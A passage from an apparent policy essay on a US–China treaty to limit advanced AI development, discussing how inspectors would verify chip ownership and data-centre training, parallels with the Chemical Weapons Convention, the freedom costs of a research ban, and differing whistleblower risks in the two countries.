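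Leaders would act on what they believe about the danger, not on its true size. A president who calls the risk a hoax is in effect treating C as close to zero. Warnings like the one in *Qiushi* could matter even though they change no law, if Chinese leaders believe them and American leaders recognize that belief as sincere.

### What a treaty would require of citizens

Inspectors enforcing a treaty like this one would have to know who owns large numbers of AI chips, enter data centres and check whether customers are training models or only using them. They would not have to watch ordinary users. The treaty also would not require anyone to cancel an election, censor political opinions or create a world government, because each state could enforce it through its own laws.

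Democracies already accept intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a surprise visit to a suspected site in another country. If the owner of an American site refuses entry, the government has to obtain a warrant. An AI treaty could include the same protection, though it would protect site owners much less in China, where judges answer to the Communist Party.

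The ban on research would restrict freedom more seriously. Governments would have to prosecute scientists for some kinds of work, and perhaps for publishing it. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a discovery that makes a translation program cheaper to train might do the same for a superintelligence. American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons design since 1946, but far fewer people work on warheads than on machine learning. A legislature that accepted such a ban should define the forbidden work narrowly and let researchers challenge the definition in court. Without a ban, however, inspectors would have to check more and more people's machines as training became cheaper.

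Whistleblowers would also face greater risks in China. An American engineer who reported a secret project to international inspectors might lose a job or be sued, whereas a Chinese engineer could go to prison for espionage. A treaty between the two countries should therefore rely less on whistleblowers and more on chips, buildings and electricity records, which inspectors can check without asking anyone to inform on their government.
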